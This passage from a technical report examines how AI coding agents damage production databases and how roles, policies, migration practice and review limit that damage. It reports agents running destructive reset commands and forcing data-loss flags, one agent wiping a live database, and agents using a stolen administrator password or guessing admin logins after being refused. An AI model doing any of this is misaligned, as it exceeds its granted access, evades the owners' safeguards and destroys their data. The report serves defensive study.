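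*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring risk. It uses operating-system, database and online-service tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models could complete with full information. Each request was then given one of four kinds of fault: an unclear goal, a missing necessary value, ambiguous wording or a false assumption. In the shop, "Delete the orders from before" lacks a date, and "Empty the archive table" rests on a false assumption if the shop has no such table. Davidson and Kaplan called this last kind of request impossible. It has no correct reading, so an agent that goes ahead has to invent one.

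Performance fell by about 40% when the requests contained these faults. Because Bao and colleagues had first checked that the tasks were solvable, most of the drop probably comes from the faults rather than from the difficulty of the tasks. The agents also went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases instead of stopping to clarify, even though they had a specific way to ask for missing values or for confirmation. (Being able to ask helped in the operating system and database tasks, but made results worse with online services.)

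The 70% figure is more relevant to a production database than the fall in performance, because it concerns what agents do when they ought to be uncertain. Bao and colleagues count an action as unsafe if the agent uses a high-risk tool before it has effectively clarified or refused the request, so an agent that guesses correctly and deletes exactly the right rows still counts as unsafe. That seems a reasonable way to judge an agent's habits, since the agent may guess wrong the next time, but the rate of damage would be lower than 70%.

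### When only the surroundings show the danger

A request that seems clear and harmless can be dangerous, depending on where the agent is working. "Reset the database" is a routine request in a development copy but disastrous in production. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the agent has to notice other evidence, such as a production address in a settings file or a warning in the project's notes.

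*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents notice signs that a request is unsafe to carry out directly. It gave 13 models 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects, with real files, commands and in some cases databases, and examined the agents' actions rather than their statements. In 241 tasks, the request seemed reasonable, but something in the project showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. Another 289 contained a planted malicious instruction. The remaining 186 had no attacker and no warning, but offered the agent a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do.

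The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, committed a harmful violation in 54.7% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 63.9%. These rates exclude runs in which the model failed at the task or refused it when it could have been done safely. Across all runs, Opus 4.6 committed a violation in about 47%, completed the task safely in 31%, and justifiably refused in about 8%.

Violations were most common in tasks where only the project showed the danger. The rate across all models was 82.5%, compared with 70.1% for planted instructions and 68.3% for risky shortcuts. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 63.1% and GPT-5.4 had 66.5%. Hu and colleagues repeated 100 of the 716 tasks with three different programs for running the agents, and this type of task had the highest violation rate each time, averaging between 79.0% and 84.0%. So the result does not seem to come from one badly designed agent program.

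In these tasks, agents often commit violations because they misread which environment the person means. Someone who asks for a database reset so that the tests will run presumably means a test database, and an agent that resets production has followed the words but not the intention. In other cases, the person may have meant production and overlooked the warning, so the agent has understood the request but the person's assumption is wrong. Either way, the agent should stop and point out the conflict before doing anything. The models seldom did this in time. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the risk only after it had done the harm.

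Hu and colleagues also labelled the cause of each harmful run. They attributed 47.7% to "task misunderstood", 25.4% to following a planted instruction, and 25.1% to carrying out a harmful operation on request. This is the best available sign that misunderstanding matters more than the publicised incidents suggest. But the label probably covers more than misread requests, since an agent can understand what someone wants and still misjudge what a command will do. The shares also depend on the mix of tasks, since misunderstandings will be common if a third of the tasks contain a warning that is easy to miss.

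The 82.5% figure does not predict how often models will fail in ordinary work. Hu and colleagues designed every task to contain a danger, so the figure doesn't account for how often a manager's request contains one. Their test environments also lack the cloud permissions and company controls that might stop a bad command in a real production system.

A violation in SABER is a closer measure of damage than a failed task is, because a run can complete the task and still count as harmful. But some runs with violations may have destroyed nothing. Hu and colleagues count destructive changes to files and data as violations, but they also count a run if the agent issues a command that matches a list of dangerous patterns or merely recommends an unsafe action.

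## Schema migrations run by agents

An agent building a new feature often has to change the database's structure, and one short statement in such a schema migration can affect every row in a table. Migration tools also tend to include commands that wipe a database. Developers need these for test copies, but an agent may run them on production.

### How migration tools work

If a developer types an `ALTER TABLE` statement straight into the production database, the staging and development copies will have a different structure. A migration tool avoids this by storing each change as a file alongside the application's source code. The shop's folder might contain `001_create_orders.sql`, `002_add_status.sql` and `003_add_cancelled_on.sql`. In each database, the tool keeps a small table of the files it has run there. If production's table lists the first two files, the tool runs the third and adds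 it to the table. All the copies therefore go through the same changes in the same order.

Many tools can also write these files. A developer edits a description of the structure she wants, and the tool compares it with the current structure and generates statements to change the current one to match. To work out the current structure, some tools run all the existing files on an empty scratch database. If somebody has changed production by hand, the files no longer describe it. Developers call this mismatch drift.

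The comparison covers the tables' structure but not the reason for the change, so renaming a column looks the same as removing one and adding another. Kaplan and Davidson's problem also applies here, because several changes fit the same description but affect the data differently.

### Migrations that lose data

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to rename the `address` column on orders to `shipping_address`. An agent or tool working only from the old and new structures may write:

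`ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN address; ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN shipping_address text;`

Both statements run without an error, and the table ends up with exactly the columns the developer wanted. But the new column is empty, and all 10,000 orders have lost their address. The safe form keeps the values:

`ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN address TO shipping_address;`

Checking afterwards that `shipping_address` exists would not reveal the difference. Somebody has to count the orders that still have an address.

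A change of type can damage values while leaving every row in place. If an agent tries to shorten the customers' postcode column to five characters, PostgreSQL refuses as long as any postcode is longer. But the agent can get past the error by adding an explicit conversion:

`ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN postcode TYPE varchar(5) USING postcode::varchar(5);`

PostgreSQL then cuts "M1 1AE" to "M1 1A" without raising an error. Some conversions don't need this override. If the agent changes prices from decimals to whole numbers, PostgreSQL rounds £12.49 to £12. A filter for dangerous commands helps little here, because the statement contains no `DROP` or `DELETE`. Kaya and colleagues wrote such a filter, and it missed the scripted mistake that narrowed a column's type.

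Adding a required column raises the question of what to put in the existing rows. `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency varchar(3) NOT NULL;` fails in PostgreSQL because 10,000 orders would have no currency. MySQL accepts it and fills the column with empty strings, which satisfy the rule but mean nothing. An agent can satisfy either engine by supplying a default:

`ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency varchar(3) NOT NULL DEFAULT 'GBP';`

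This is correct if every order was in pounds. If the shop has also sold in euros, the statement labels those orders wrongly, and no later query will raise an error. The agent therefore needs to know the right value for old orders, which is a fact about the business. Once the old rows have their value, the developer may also want to remove the default, so that a program that omits the currency from a new order gets an error.

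### Migrations that stop live traffic

A migration can take an application offline without damaging any data. Most forms of `ALTER TABLE` in PostgreSQL lock the table, so no other connection can read or write it until the transaction ends. A simple rename takes milliseconds, but a type change that makes PostgreSQL rewrite the whole table may take many minutes if the table has hundreds of millions of rows.

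Even a quick schema change can block queries for a long time. If a slow sales report is reading the orders table, an `ALTER TABLE` on that table has to wait for the report to finish. Later queries, including those from customers trying to pay, wait behind the `ALTER TABLE`. An agent can also prolong the lock if it opens a transaction, changes the table and then spends half a minute composing its next step while the table stays locked.

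`SET lock_timeout = '2s';` makes PostgreSQL cancel any statement that waits more than two seconds for a lock. The migration then fails harmlessly, and the agent can retry it when the database is less busy. The setting doesn't limit how long the agent can hold a lock it already has.

### When a migration fails midway

Suppose a migration file removes the customers' phone numbers and then adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address:

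`ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone; ALTER TABLE customers ADD UNIQUE (email);`

If two customers do share an address, the second statement fails, and whether the phone numbers can be rolled back depends on the engine. PostgreSQL and SQLite can include most structural changes in a transaction, so if the tool has opened one, it can roll back and restore the phone column with its contents. MySQL and MariaDB commit before each structural statement, so a rollback after the failure doesn't restore the phone numbers. Kaya and colleagues confirmed this with a dropped table, which a rollback restored on PostgreSQL and SQLite but not on MySQL or MariaDB.

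The automatic commit also affects ordinary changes made earlier in the same transaction. If an agent on MySQL opens a transaction, updates 300 orders as a trial and then adds a column, adding the column commits the updates. PostgreSQL has exceptions too, such as `DROP DATABASE`, which it won't run inside a transaction and so can't roll back.

PostgreSQL's ability to undo structural changes doesn't help if the tool never opens a transaction. One of the mistakes Kaya and colleagues scripted was a migration that failed midway. It permanently destroyed or altered protected rows on all four engines, including PostgreSQL, presumably because each statement had committed separately.

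After such a failure, the database matches neither the old structure nor the new one. Running the file again fails at the first statement because the phone column no longer exists. A person would probably work out which statements had taken effect and write a repair. An agent might do the same, but it may also find that the migration tool offers a much simpler way to get a database that matches the files.

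### Reset commands

That simpler way is to erase the database and run all the files from the beginning. In a development copy, this deletes a few rows of test data. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes how this works in Prisma, a widely used toolkit that connects applications to databases and manages their migrations. Its `prisma migrate reset` command wipes the database, and older versions suggested it whenever they reached a state they could not handle. Madden also warns about `prisma db push` and similar commands in other tools, which change a database to match the structure described in the code and delete any data that no longer fits.

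The tools did have warnings, but when a program ran one of these commands with nobody at the keyboard, the error message included the option that would force it through, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make a command succeed will often use that option. Madden cites a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production. The models Hu and colleagues tested often took such shortcuts too.

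Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5. Since version 6.15, it has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, unless a person consents. This protection works only if Prisma detects the agent, and it covers only the commands Prisma's developers have identified as destructive.

Madden, who was promoting a new version of Prisma, claims that a handful of such commands cause most data loss by agents, but he gives no count. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents removed a server or a disk without using a migration tool.

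### Production as scratch space, July 2026

On July 28, 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The database was on Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and the fullest report based on that post is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault").

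The developer, who was reworking the site's comparison pages, had connected the agent directly to the production database and allowed it to explore the code, run commands and fix problems in the structure and content. The agent eventually ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two database schemas. To do this, Prisma may need a shadow database, a scratch database on which it runs the existing migration files. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's.

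Madden explains that Prisma empties a shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because such a database is not supposed to contain anything of value. So it erased production and began to rebuild the tables from the project's migration folder, which was out of date. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about tools and 21 comparison configurations. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because they were not in the old files. A few minutes later the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done.

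Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from copies that survived elsewhere and had to rebuild and refill the rest of the site. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database gives the share that came from backups, but both indicate that most of the content came back.

According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused production with a test environment. That may be right, but the command is equally consistent with the agent recognizing the production address and not realizing that Prisma would wipe any database passed to it under that option. The agent's apology can't show which explanation is correct, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's couldn't. Either way, the agent hardly misread a request, since nobody had asked for a reset and it seems to have run the command only to make a comparison.

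Safeguards that look for dangerous commands would have trouble catching this case, since a command named "diff" sounds harmless and normally is. A rule requiring approval for `prisma migrate reset` would not have applied. Antipov reports the broader advice to require confirmation for `prisma migrate` commands in general, which would have caught this one if the person confirming it had noticed the address. Separate credentials would have been more dependable, because an agent without production's address and password could not have put them in the wrong place.

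Two days after the incident, Madden presented Prisma 8 as a version that removes this danger. It has no reset command and needs no shadow database, because it plans a migration by comparing two versions of a file. Each database carries a marker that records the version of its structure, and a migration won't run unless the marker matches its starting point. Madden says this stops a migration when the connection address is wrong, but it does so only if the intended and actual databases are at different versions. When staging and production have the same structure, as they often do between releases, their markers should also match, and a migration meant for staging would run on production. Madden also concedes that no migration tool can restrain an agent that holds the production credential, since the agent can open its own connection and run any SQL.

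### Expand and contract

The one-line rename shown earlier preserves the addresses, but it can still break the shop, because as soon as it commits, every running copy of the application that queries `address` gets an error. Developers avoid this with expand and contract, which adds the new structure first and removes the old one only when nothing uses it. For the rename, this takes five steps.

1. Add the new column and leave it optional, so that existing programs can ignore it: `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN shipping_address text;`
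2. Release a version of the application that writes every new or changed address to both columns but still reads the old one.
3. Copy the existing addresses in batches, so that no single statement locks many rows for long: `UPDATE orders SET shipping_address = address WHERE shipping_address IS NULL AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 1000;`
4. Check that the two columns agree in every row, then release a version that reads the new column. It should go on writing to both, in case the developers need to return to the previous version.
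5. When nothing has read the old column for some days, stop writing to it and remove it: `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN address;`

The application has to start writing to both columns before the agent copies the existing addresses. Otherwise, a customer who moved house in between would have the new address in one column and the old address in the other. Any program that bypasses the application, including an agent writing its own SQL, can cause the same mismatch. A trigger, which is code that the database itself runs whenever a row changes, can keep the two columns in step whoever makes the change.

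The same method works for the other faulty migrations. The agent adds a second postcode column instead of shortening the existing one, copies the values that fit and lists those that don't. It adds the currency column as optional, fills it in for old orders and makes it required only after somebody has checked them.

This approach suits agents well because only the last step destroys anything. An agent can carry out the earlier steps and leave the final `DROP` to a person. A mistake in the earlier steps usually leaves the original column available for a second attempt. However, a five-word request becomes several releases spread over days, and an agent that judges its work by whether the column has the new name has little reason to choose this approach unless someone has told it to. A small business that can go offline for a minute at night may reasonably prefer the one-line rename.

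### Linters, rehearsals and review

A migration linter reads a migration file and reports risky statements before anyone runs it. It can flag a dropped column, a required column without a default, or an index that will block writes while PostgreSQL builds it. Because it applies fixed rules, it catches the same pattern every time, however confident the agent's explanation is. Prisma 8 has a similar built-in feature that labels each operation in a plan as additive, widening, data or destructive, and Madden suggests that a team's automated checks can read the label.

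A linter checks the text of the migration file, and perhaps the previous structure of the database, but not the rows. It can report that a migration drops the phone column, but not that two customers share an email address. To find problems in the data, developers have to run the migration on realistic data. Some hosting services can create a branch of a database, a copy that at first shares the original's storage and stores only later changes, so even a large database takes little time to copy. The agent runs the migration on the branch, and somebody compares the number of rows and empty values before and after.

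Rehearsing a migration in staging may miss duplicate email addresses if the customers there are invented. A branch of production would reveal the duplicates, but it also contains real customers' data and needs protecting accordingly. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would do such a rehearsal remotely, so that the agent never holds a credential for the database. His claim that it will establish "with certainty" whether a migration is safe to deploy is too strong, because a copy without live traffic can't show how long the `ALTER TABLE` will wait behind other queries, and the production data may change between the rehearsal and the real run.

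Teams can also treat the migration file like any other code. The agent proposes the file, a second person reviews it, and an automated process with its own credential runs it. A reviewer who sees `DROP COLUMN address` next to `ADD COLUMN shipping_address` has a good chance of recognising a botched rename, and can ask what the old orders should contain. This process only protects changes that go through the file. It would not have prevented the damage in the July case, which came from an address the agent typed into a command.

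### How well models write migrations

A good evaluation of migrations would start with tables that already contain data and check the rows afterwards. Zheng and colleagues test a related skill in one part of their benchmark, where models turn a design into statements that create new tables in SQLite. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 85.71% of the tables and 77.35% of the fields right. Newer models would probably do better, but the task starts without any data, so it can't test whether a model would lose existing records.

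Kaya and colleagues come closer with a task that asks the agent to add a required currency field to the production orders, all of which are in Turkish lira. The request supplies the value for old rows, which removes one of the harder parts. They treat the task as secondary because some of their database systems have no fixed table structure. The task's most striking result is that in 18 of the 288 trials with restricted accounts, the agent was refused the change, then found an administrator's password in a table and used it to alter the structure.

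## What the database lets the agent do: roles, grants and constraints

A database rejects a statement if the account running it lacks the necessary permission, no matter how the agent arrived at that statement. Administrators can limit an account's permissions in five ways.

| Axis | A limit for the shop's agent | How PostgreSQL sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read, insert and update, but not delete | A separate privilege for each operation |
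| Object | Only the orders table, and in it only the status column | Privileges on named tables or columns |
| Rows | Only orders that have not been shipped | Row-level policies |
| Environment | Production or staging, but not both | A separate login for each copy |
| Duration | Until the end of the month | An expiry date on the password, or a later `REVOKE` |

An account's permissions can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. If an account can only delete orders but works in both staging and production, an agent using it to clean up staging can still empty the production orders table.

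Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight principles for designing secure systems. Saltzer had listed it a year earlier in an overview of security in Multics, an early time-sharing system. The rule limits damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks, so it also applies to agents that nobody has tampered with, such as the three that deleted the founders' data.

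### Why a limit that must hold belongs in the engine

A limit that must always hold should be enforced by the database engine. A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, but the engine checks permissions on every statement, whatever the model's input or reasoning.

Few people would dispute the claim about prompts, since an instruction is only more text for the model to consider. But the argument also depends on how often models break these instructions. If they broke one only once in a million SQL statements, many teams could reasonably settle for a prompt.

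*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models break permissions they have been told about. The researchers took three collections of database requests, covering 53 databases, and had a language model invent plausible job roles for each database, with a list of the columns and operations each role could use. Four specialists reviewed the roles, and at least three had to approve each set. The models under test received a request, the structure of the tables and one role's permissions, and had to either write SQL that stayed within those permissions or refuse.

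A violation is SQL that exceeds the role's permissions or answers a request the model should have refused. The table gives violations as a share of all requests.

| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests a model should refuse | 47% | 65% | 76% |
| Violations by GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Violations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Violations by Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

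Snowflake-R1-7b is a small model specialised in writing SQL. Its violation rates on Spider and BIRD are almost equal to the shares of requests it should have refused, so it seems to have refused hardly anything. GPT-5 and Claude did much better, but even their lowest rates are far too high for a rule that must always hold. They did worst on LiveSQLBench, the only one of the three collections that includes changes to data. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well violate permissions less often.

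Fei and colleagues also tried some common remedies. Hiding the tables and columns that the role couldn't use reduced violations for four of the five models tested on BIRD, but GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It often wrote queries using only permitted columns when those columns could not answer the question. The database would run such a query without an error and return a wrong answer. Training a model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests cut one model's violations on Spider from about 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused 20% of all requests. Adding examples to the prompt brought no consistent improvement.

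The database engine checks the permissions of the role an agent connects with, so the protection depends on how that role is set up. A superuser skips the checks, and a table's owner can drop it. PostgreSQL can also run a function with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and by default any role can call a new function. An agent with a narrow role might therefore use a carelessly written function to do what it couldn't do directly.

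The most serious gap in role restrictions is that an agent can log in with a stronger credential if it finds one. Kaya and colleagues put an administrator's name and password in one of the shop's tables. In 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents queried that table in 384, saw the credential in 106 and used it in 24. In 23 of those 24 trials, the database engine had first refused something the agent tried under its own role. It still accepted the agent's administrator login because the password was valid.

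Only two of the four main models used the credential, and all four were small. But agents that look for a way around a refusal may not be rare. In 127 of 288 trials of a separate task, where the agents never found the password, they guessed administrator names and tried to log in under them. The engine rejected every attempt.

So the conclusion holds if the agent can't obtain a stronger credential and someone can express the limit as a permission. It is easy to write a permission that forbids deleting orders, but hard to write one that allows deleting only the orders the manager has in mind, because the database has no record of which ones she means.

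Instructions are still useful alongside permissions. Fei and colleagues point out that a refusal by the engine is safe but leaves the request unresolved. An agent whose instructions describe its permissions can tell the manager at once that it isn't allowed to delete orders, instead of trying several forbidden statements first.

### A role for the shop's agent

Suppose the shop wants an agent that can look up orders, enter new ones and record that an order has been packed or shipped. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could begin with a role that holds the permissions but can't log in:

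`CREATE ROLE shop_agent NOLOGIN;`

She then lists what the role can read:

`GRANT SELECT ON orders, order_lines, products TO shop_agent;`

`GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON customers TO shop_agent;`

The agent can see customers' names but not their email addresses or phone numbers. PostgreSQL's shorter form, `GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA`, would include any table that contains a password. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the restricted accounts could read the table that held the administrator's credential. Granting them access only to a list of needed tables would have prevented this.

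Two more lines let the agent add orders and change their status:

`GRANT INSERT ON orders TO shop_agent;`

`GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO shop_agent;`

The column name in brackets means the agent can't change an order's address, total or date. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, an administrator can limit reading, inserting and updating to particular columns, but `DELETE` and `TRUNCATE` apply only to whole tables. She should grant the narrow permission from the start. If she first grants `UPDATE` on the whole table and then revokes it for the address column, the agent can still change addresses, because the permission on the table remains.

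The role has no `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE` permission because nobody has granted either. Withholding only `TRUNCATE` would protect the data much less. When Kaya and colleagues asked agents to free disk space and the engine rejected `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`, the agents then removed rows from the same table with `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

The role must not own the tables either. PostgreSQL treats the right to alter or drop a table as part of owning it, so an administrator can't grant or revoke that right separately. Members of the owning role inherit the right too. A developer can easily overlook this if the agent shares the migration tool's login, which usually owns every table the tool has created.

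### Limiting rows, time and environment

So far the agent can change the status of any of the 10,000 orders. A row-level policy attaches a condition to the table, and the engine applies it to every statement the role runs:

`ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;`

`CREATE POLICY agent_reads ON orders FOR SELECT TO shop_agent USING (true);`

`CREATE POLICY agent_adds ON orders FOR INSERT TO shop_agent WITH CHECK (status = 'new');`

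`CREATE POLICY agent_updates ON orders FOR UPDATE TO shop_agent USING (status IN ('new', 'packed')) WITH CHECK (status IN ('packed', 'shipped'));`

The first line hides every order from ordinary roles until a policy grants them access. The shop's website uses one of these roles, so the administrator needs to write a policy for it before she runs the first line. The next two lines let the agent read all orders and add only new ones.

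In the last policy, `USING` selects the existing rows the agent can update, and `WITH CHECK` tests the values those rows would have after the update. Suppose 300 of 10,000 orders are new or packed. If the agent omits the `WHERE` clause when it marks order 42 as shipped, the statement changes only those 300 orders. If it tries to mark them as cancelled, PostgreSQL raises an error and changes nothing.

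A row that fails the `USING` condition causes no error. If order 42 has already been cancelled, the agent's update returns `UPDATE 0`, as if the order did not exist. An agent that doesn't check the row count may report that it marked the order as shipped.

Row-level policies don't apply to superusers or, by default, to the table's owner. They also don't apply to `TRUNCATE`, which is another reason to withhold that privilege from the agent.

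The agent still needs a way to log in:

`CREATE ROLE support_agent_production LOGIN PASSWORD '...' VALID UNTIL '2026-12-31' IN ROLE shop_agent;`

After the expiry date, PostgreSQL rejects the password for new connections, but connections that are already open continue to work, and the role's permissions never expire. To end access at a definite time, the administrator has to revoke the role's membership of `shop_agent` or schedule a program to do it.

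The staging copy should have its own login with a different password, and preferably its own server, so that the staging password does not work in production.

Each agent should also have its own login. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and describe it as "the unit of accountability". If the support agent and the website share a login, the database's log can't show which of them changed an order.

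### The three readings under different roles

The manager now types "Delete the old cancelled orders," which has the same three readings as before, covering 400, 520 or all 1,200 orders. With the role above, PostgreSQL rejects all three statements, including the one that matches what the manager meant.

Suppose the administrator creates another role, `shop_cleaner`, that can read and delete orders and has a policy allowing it to delete any row. She could also limit it to orders that customers cancelled long ago:

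`CREATE POLICY cleaner_deletes ON orders FOR DELETE TO shop_cleaner USING (status = 'cancelled' AND cancelled_on < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1 year');`

The table shows how many rows each statement would delete.

| Statement the agent writes | Role without `DELETE` | `DELETE` on any order | `DELETE` limited by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled over a year ago | Refused | 400 | 400 |
| Cancelled, and placed over a year ago | Refused | 520 | 400 |
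| All cancelled orders | Refused | 1,200 | 400 |
| No `WHERE` clause | Refused | 10,000 | 400 |

If the agent has plain `DELETE` permission, the orders it deletes depend entirely on how it interprets the instruction. Under the policy, it deletes the same 400 orders whichever interpretation it chooses, even if its statement has no condition, because the administrator has already defined "old". If the manager wanted all 1,200 orders deleted, she gets a partial deletion with no error message, though the agent can delete the rest later if someone widens the policy.

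Deleting orders can also affect tables the role has no permission on. If the database is set to delete an order's lines along with the order, PostgreSQL deletes the lines with the permissions of the owner of the order lines table. An administrator who grants `DELETE` on one table should check which others depend on it.

The main weakness of permissions is that they can't stop the agent from changing the wrong row within the allowed scope. If the manager asks the agent to mark order 42 as shipped and it marks order 43 instead, the database will accept the change if both orders are packed. The administrator could narrow the scope further, for example by replacing the agent's `UPDATE` permission with a function that marks one order as shipped. A single call could then no longer change 300 orders, but it could still change order 43 instead of order 42.

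Permissions also don't stop an agent from choosing the wrong environment if one account works in both. Kaya and colleagues scripted a cleanup meant for staging but ran it on production. All three systems where they tried it let their restricted accounts run it, because it was an ordinary deletion within those accounts' permissions.

### Constraints as a further refusal

A permission depends on who is making a change, while a constraint depends on what the data would look like afterwards. It applies to every role, including a superuser, although a table's owner can remove it. The shop could declare that an order's total is never negative:

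`ALTER TABLE orders ADD CHECK (total >= 0);`

It could also use a foreign key, which requires every order to refer to an existing customer. These rules would catch an agent that enters a refund as an order of minus £20 or invents a customer number. They wouldn't catch an agent that marks the wrong order as shipped, because the result is still valid data.

PostgreSQL constraints can express only some of a business's rules. A `CHECK` constraint can test only one row at a time, so it can't enforce "no customer may have more than five unpaid orders". The SQL standard has included a command for such rules, `CREATE ASSERTION`, since 1992. According to *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Oracle 26ai seems to be the only major system that supports it, and only with significant limitations.

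The models in that paper's experiment ignored six rules when the prompt didn't mention them, and all six were of this harder kind. Four required identifiers, names or email addresses to be unique across several tables. One limited each instructor to five advisees, and one required everyone with the same job role to have the same access profile.

When the researchers repeated all 60 trials with the rules in the prompt, 55 responses contained a check, four had none, and one was empty. In 40 of the 55, the model added a condition so that a forbidden change would affect no rows. This usually protects the data, but the database raises no error, so the agent has to notice that the row count is zero. The other 15 checked the rule first and raised an error if the change would break it.

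Many of the checks would fail if two agents worked at once. Suppose a customer is allowed five unpaid orders and has four, and two agents each try to add one. Both count four and add an order, so the customer ends up with six. PostgreSQL can prevent this with its strictest setting, `SERIALIZABLE`, which cancels transactions whose combined result could not have come from running them one at a time. A program then has to retry the cancelled ones. Only one of the 60 responses did this. Another locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row, which would have made other programs wait to change any of them.

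This is a small study, with one scenario per rule, and the researchers read the SQL instead of running it. It still shows that putting a rule in the prompt helps a great deal but doesn't make the rule dependable. It also shows why a rule belongs in one place, since agents that write their own checks can get the locking wrong in any response.

A developer can enforce many of these rules today with a trigger, but the trigger needs the same careful locking. For a rule about unique email addresses, she can instead keep all the addresses in one extra table with an ordinary uniqueness constraint. The researchers built a prototype of a faster mechanism for PostgreSQL. It works only if every program calls its functions when writing data, so an agent that writes its own `INSERT` would bypass it.

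### What narrow access costs

Narrow access also stops agents from doing useful work. The shop's agent can't delete old orders, correct an address or add a column, and somebody has to change its role whenever its job changes.

Restricting an agent's role may only slightly reduce its success at routine work the role permits. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, restricted accounts lowered the success rate on simple reads, updates and deletions by at most nine percentage points in any database system, and none of the differences was statistically clear. However, the accounts had the permissions those tasks needed, and on three of the systems the agents did so badly even with full access that a drop would have been hard to detect.

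Diagnosing faults is harder to plan for, because nobody knows beforehand what the agent will need to see. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight incidents in a system that sends marketing messages. The agent could read the code and some of the logs. It could write queries for the production database, but a person had to run them.

Five of the incidents arose only when many processes used the database at once, and in all five the agent began with a wrong diagnosis or a fix that failed. Pinto found that each time the agent lacked access to relevant production information. In one incident, it couldn't see which process held a lock. In another, the application's log had cut off the report that would have shown which transactions were blocking each other. Four of the five also involved a reasoning error, such as overlooking a setting that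 the agent could have read in the code repository.

The restrictions also reduced safety. To see the locks, the agent had to add a query to the application and release it to production, so it had to change the live system just to read from it. Wrong guesses led the team to release fixes that didn't work.

Pinto was both the engineer directing the agent and the only person who classified its errors, and he did not compare it with an agent that had more access. Most of the calls went to a cheaper DeepSeek model, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes. Even so, nearly all the access the agent lacked was read access. The study supports widening read access but gives little reason to let an agent delete rows or drop tables. Pinto recommends a read-only interface that records every query, not a general grant of access.

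PostgreSQL's built-in role `pg_monitor` lets an account see the statements that other connections are running, without giving it permission to change any tables. Those statements can contain customers' details, so wider read access reduces customers' privacy.

Where an agent does need to write more, an administrator can widen its access for one task. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current step of its plan, while a role sets the outer limit on what it can ever do. In the shop, the agent would normally work without `DELETE`. When the manager wants a cleanup, the administrator runs the first of these lines before the task and the second afterwards:

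`GRANT shop_cleaner TO support_agent_production;`

`REVOKE shop_cleaner FROM support_agent_production;`

A person, or a program with its own credential, has to run these lines, because an agent that could grant itself the role would in effect always have it. Someone also has to remember to run the second line. The policy limiting which rows `shop_cleaner` can delete still matters, because if the role can delete any order, the manager's ambiguous request is as dangerous as before while the grant lasts.

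Temporary access may also make agents less likely to look for stronger credentials. Kaya and colleagues' agents used the administrator's password in 24 trials, and in 18 of those they were adding the currency column the person had asked for. They would not have needed the password if they had been given permission for that one change.

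## Which tools the agent can call, and how calls are recorded

Even a narrow database role limits only the statements an agent sends to the database. The agent at DataTalks.Club deleted data through Terraform, and the one at PocketOS did so through a hosting company's API (the interface through which programs manage its servers and disks). An agent with access to a backup service may also be able to delete older backups by shortening how long the service keeps them.

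A team should count an infrastructure token as write access to production, even if the token can't be used to log in to the database. A command-line tool gives the agent even broader access, because the agent can use it to run any installed program with any credential saved on the machine.

### Measuring what an agent can bring about

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's power by the outcomes it can bring about, whichever tool it uses. The paper lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file, and identifies the smallest group of participants that could make each one happen. A participant could be the agent, a person who approves its requests, or another model that reviews them. The paper applies this list to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's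 Gemini CLI.

The names of the configurations were a poor guide to what the agents could do. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the command line. In that mode, OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its building mode, all without anyone's approval. In Gemini CLI's planning mode, which also removes the command line, the number of outcomes fell from 552 to 76. Codex's full-access mode raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but the share that the agent could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100% because 279 outcomes no longer needed a reviewer.

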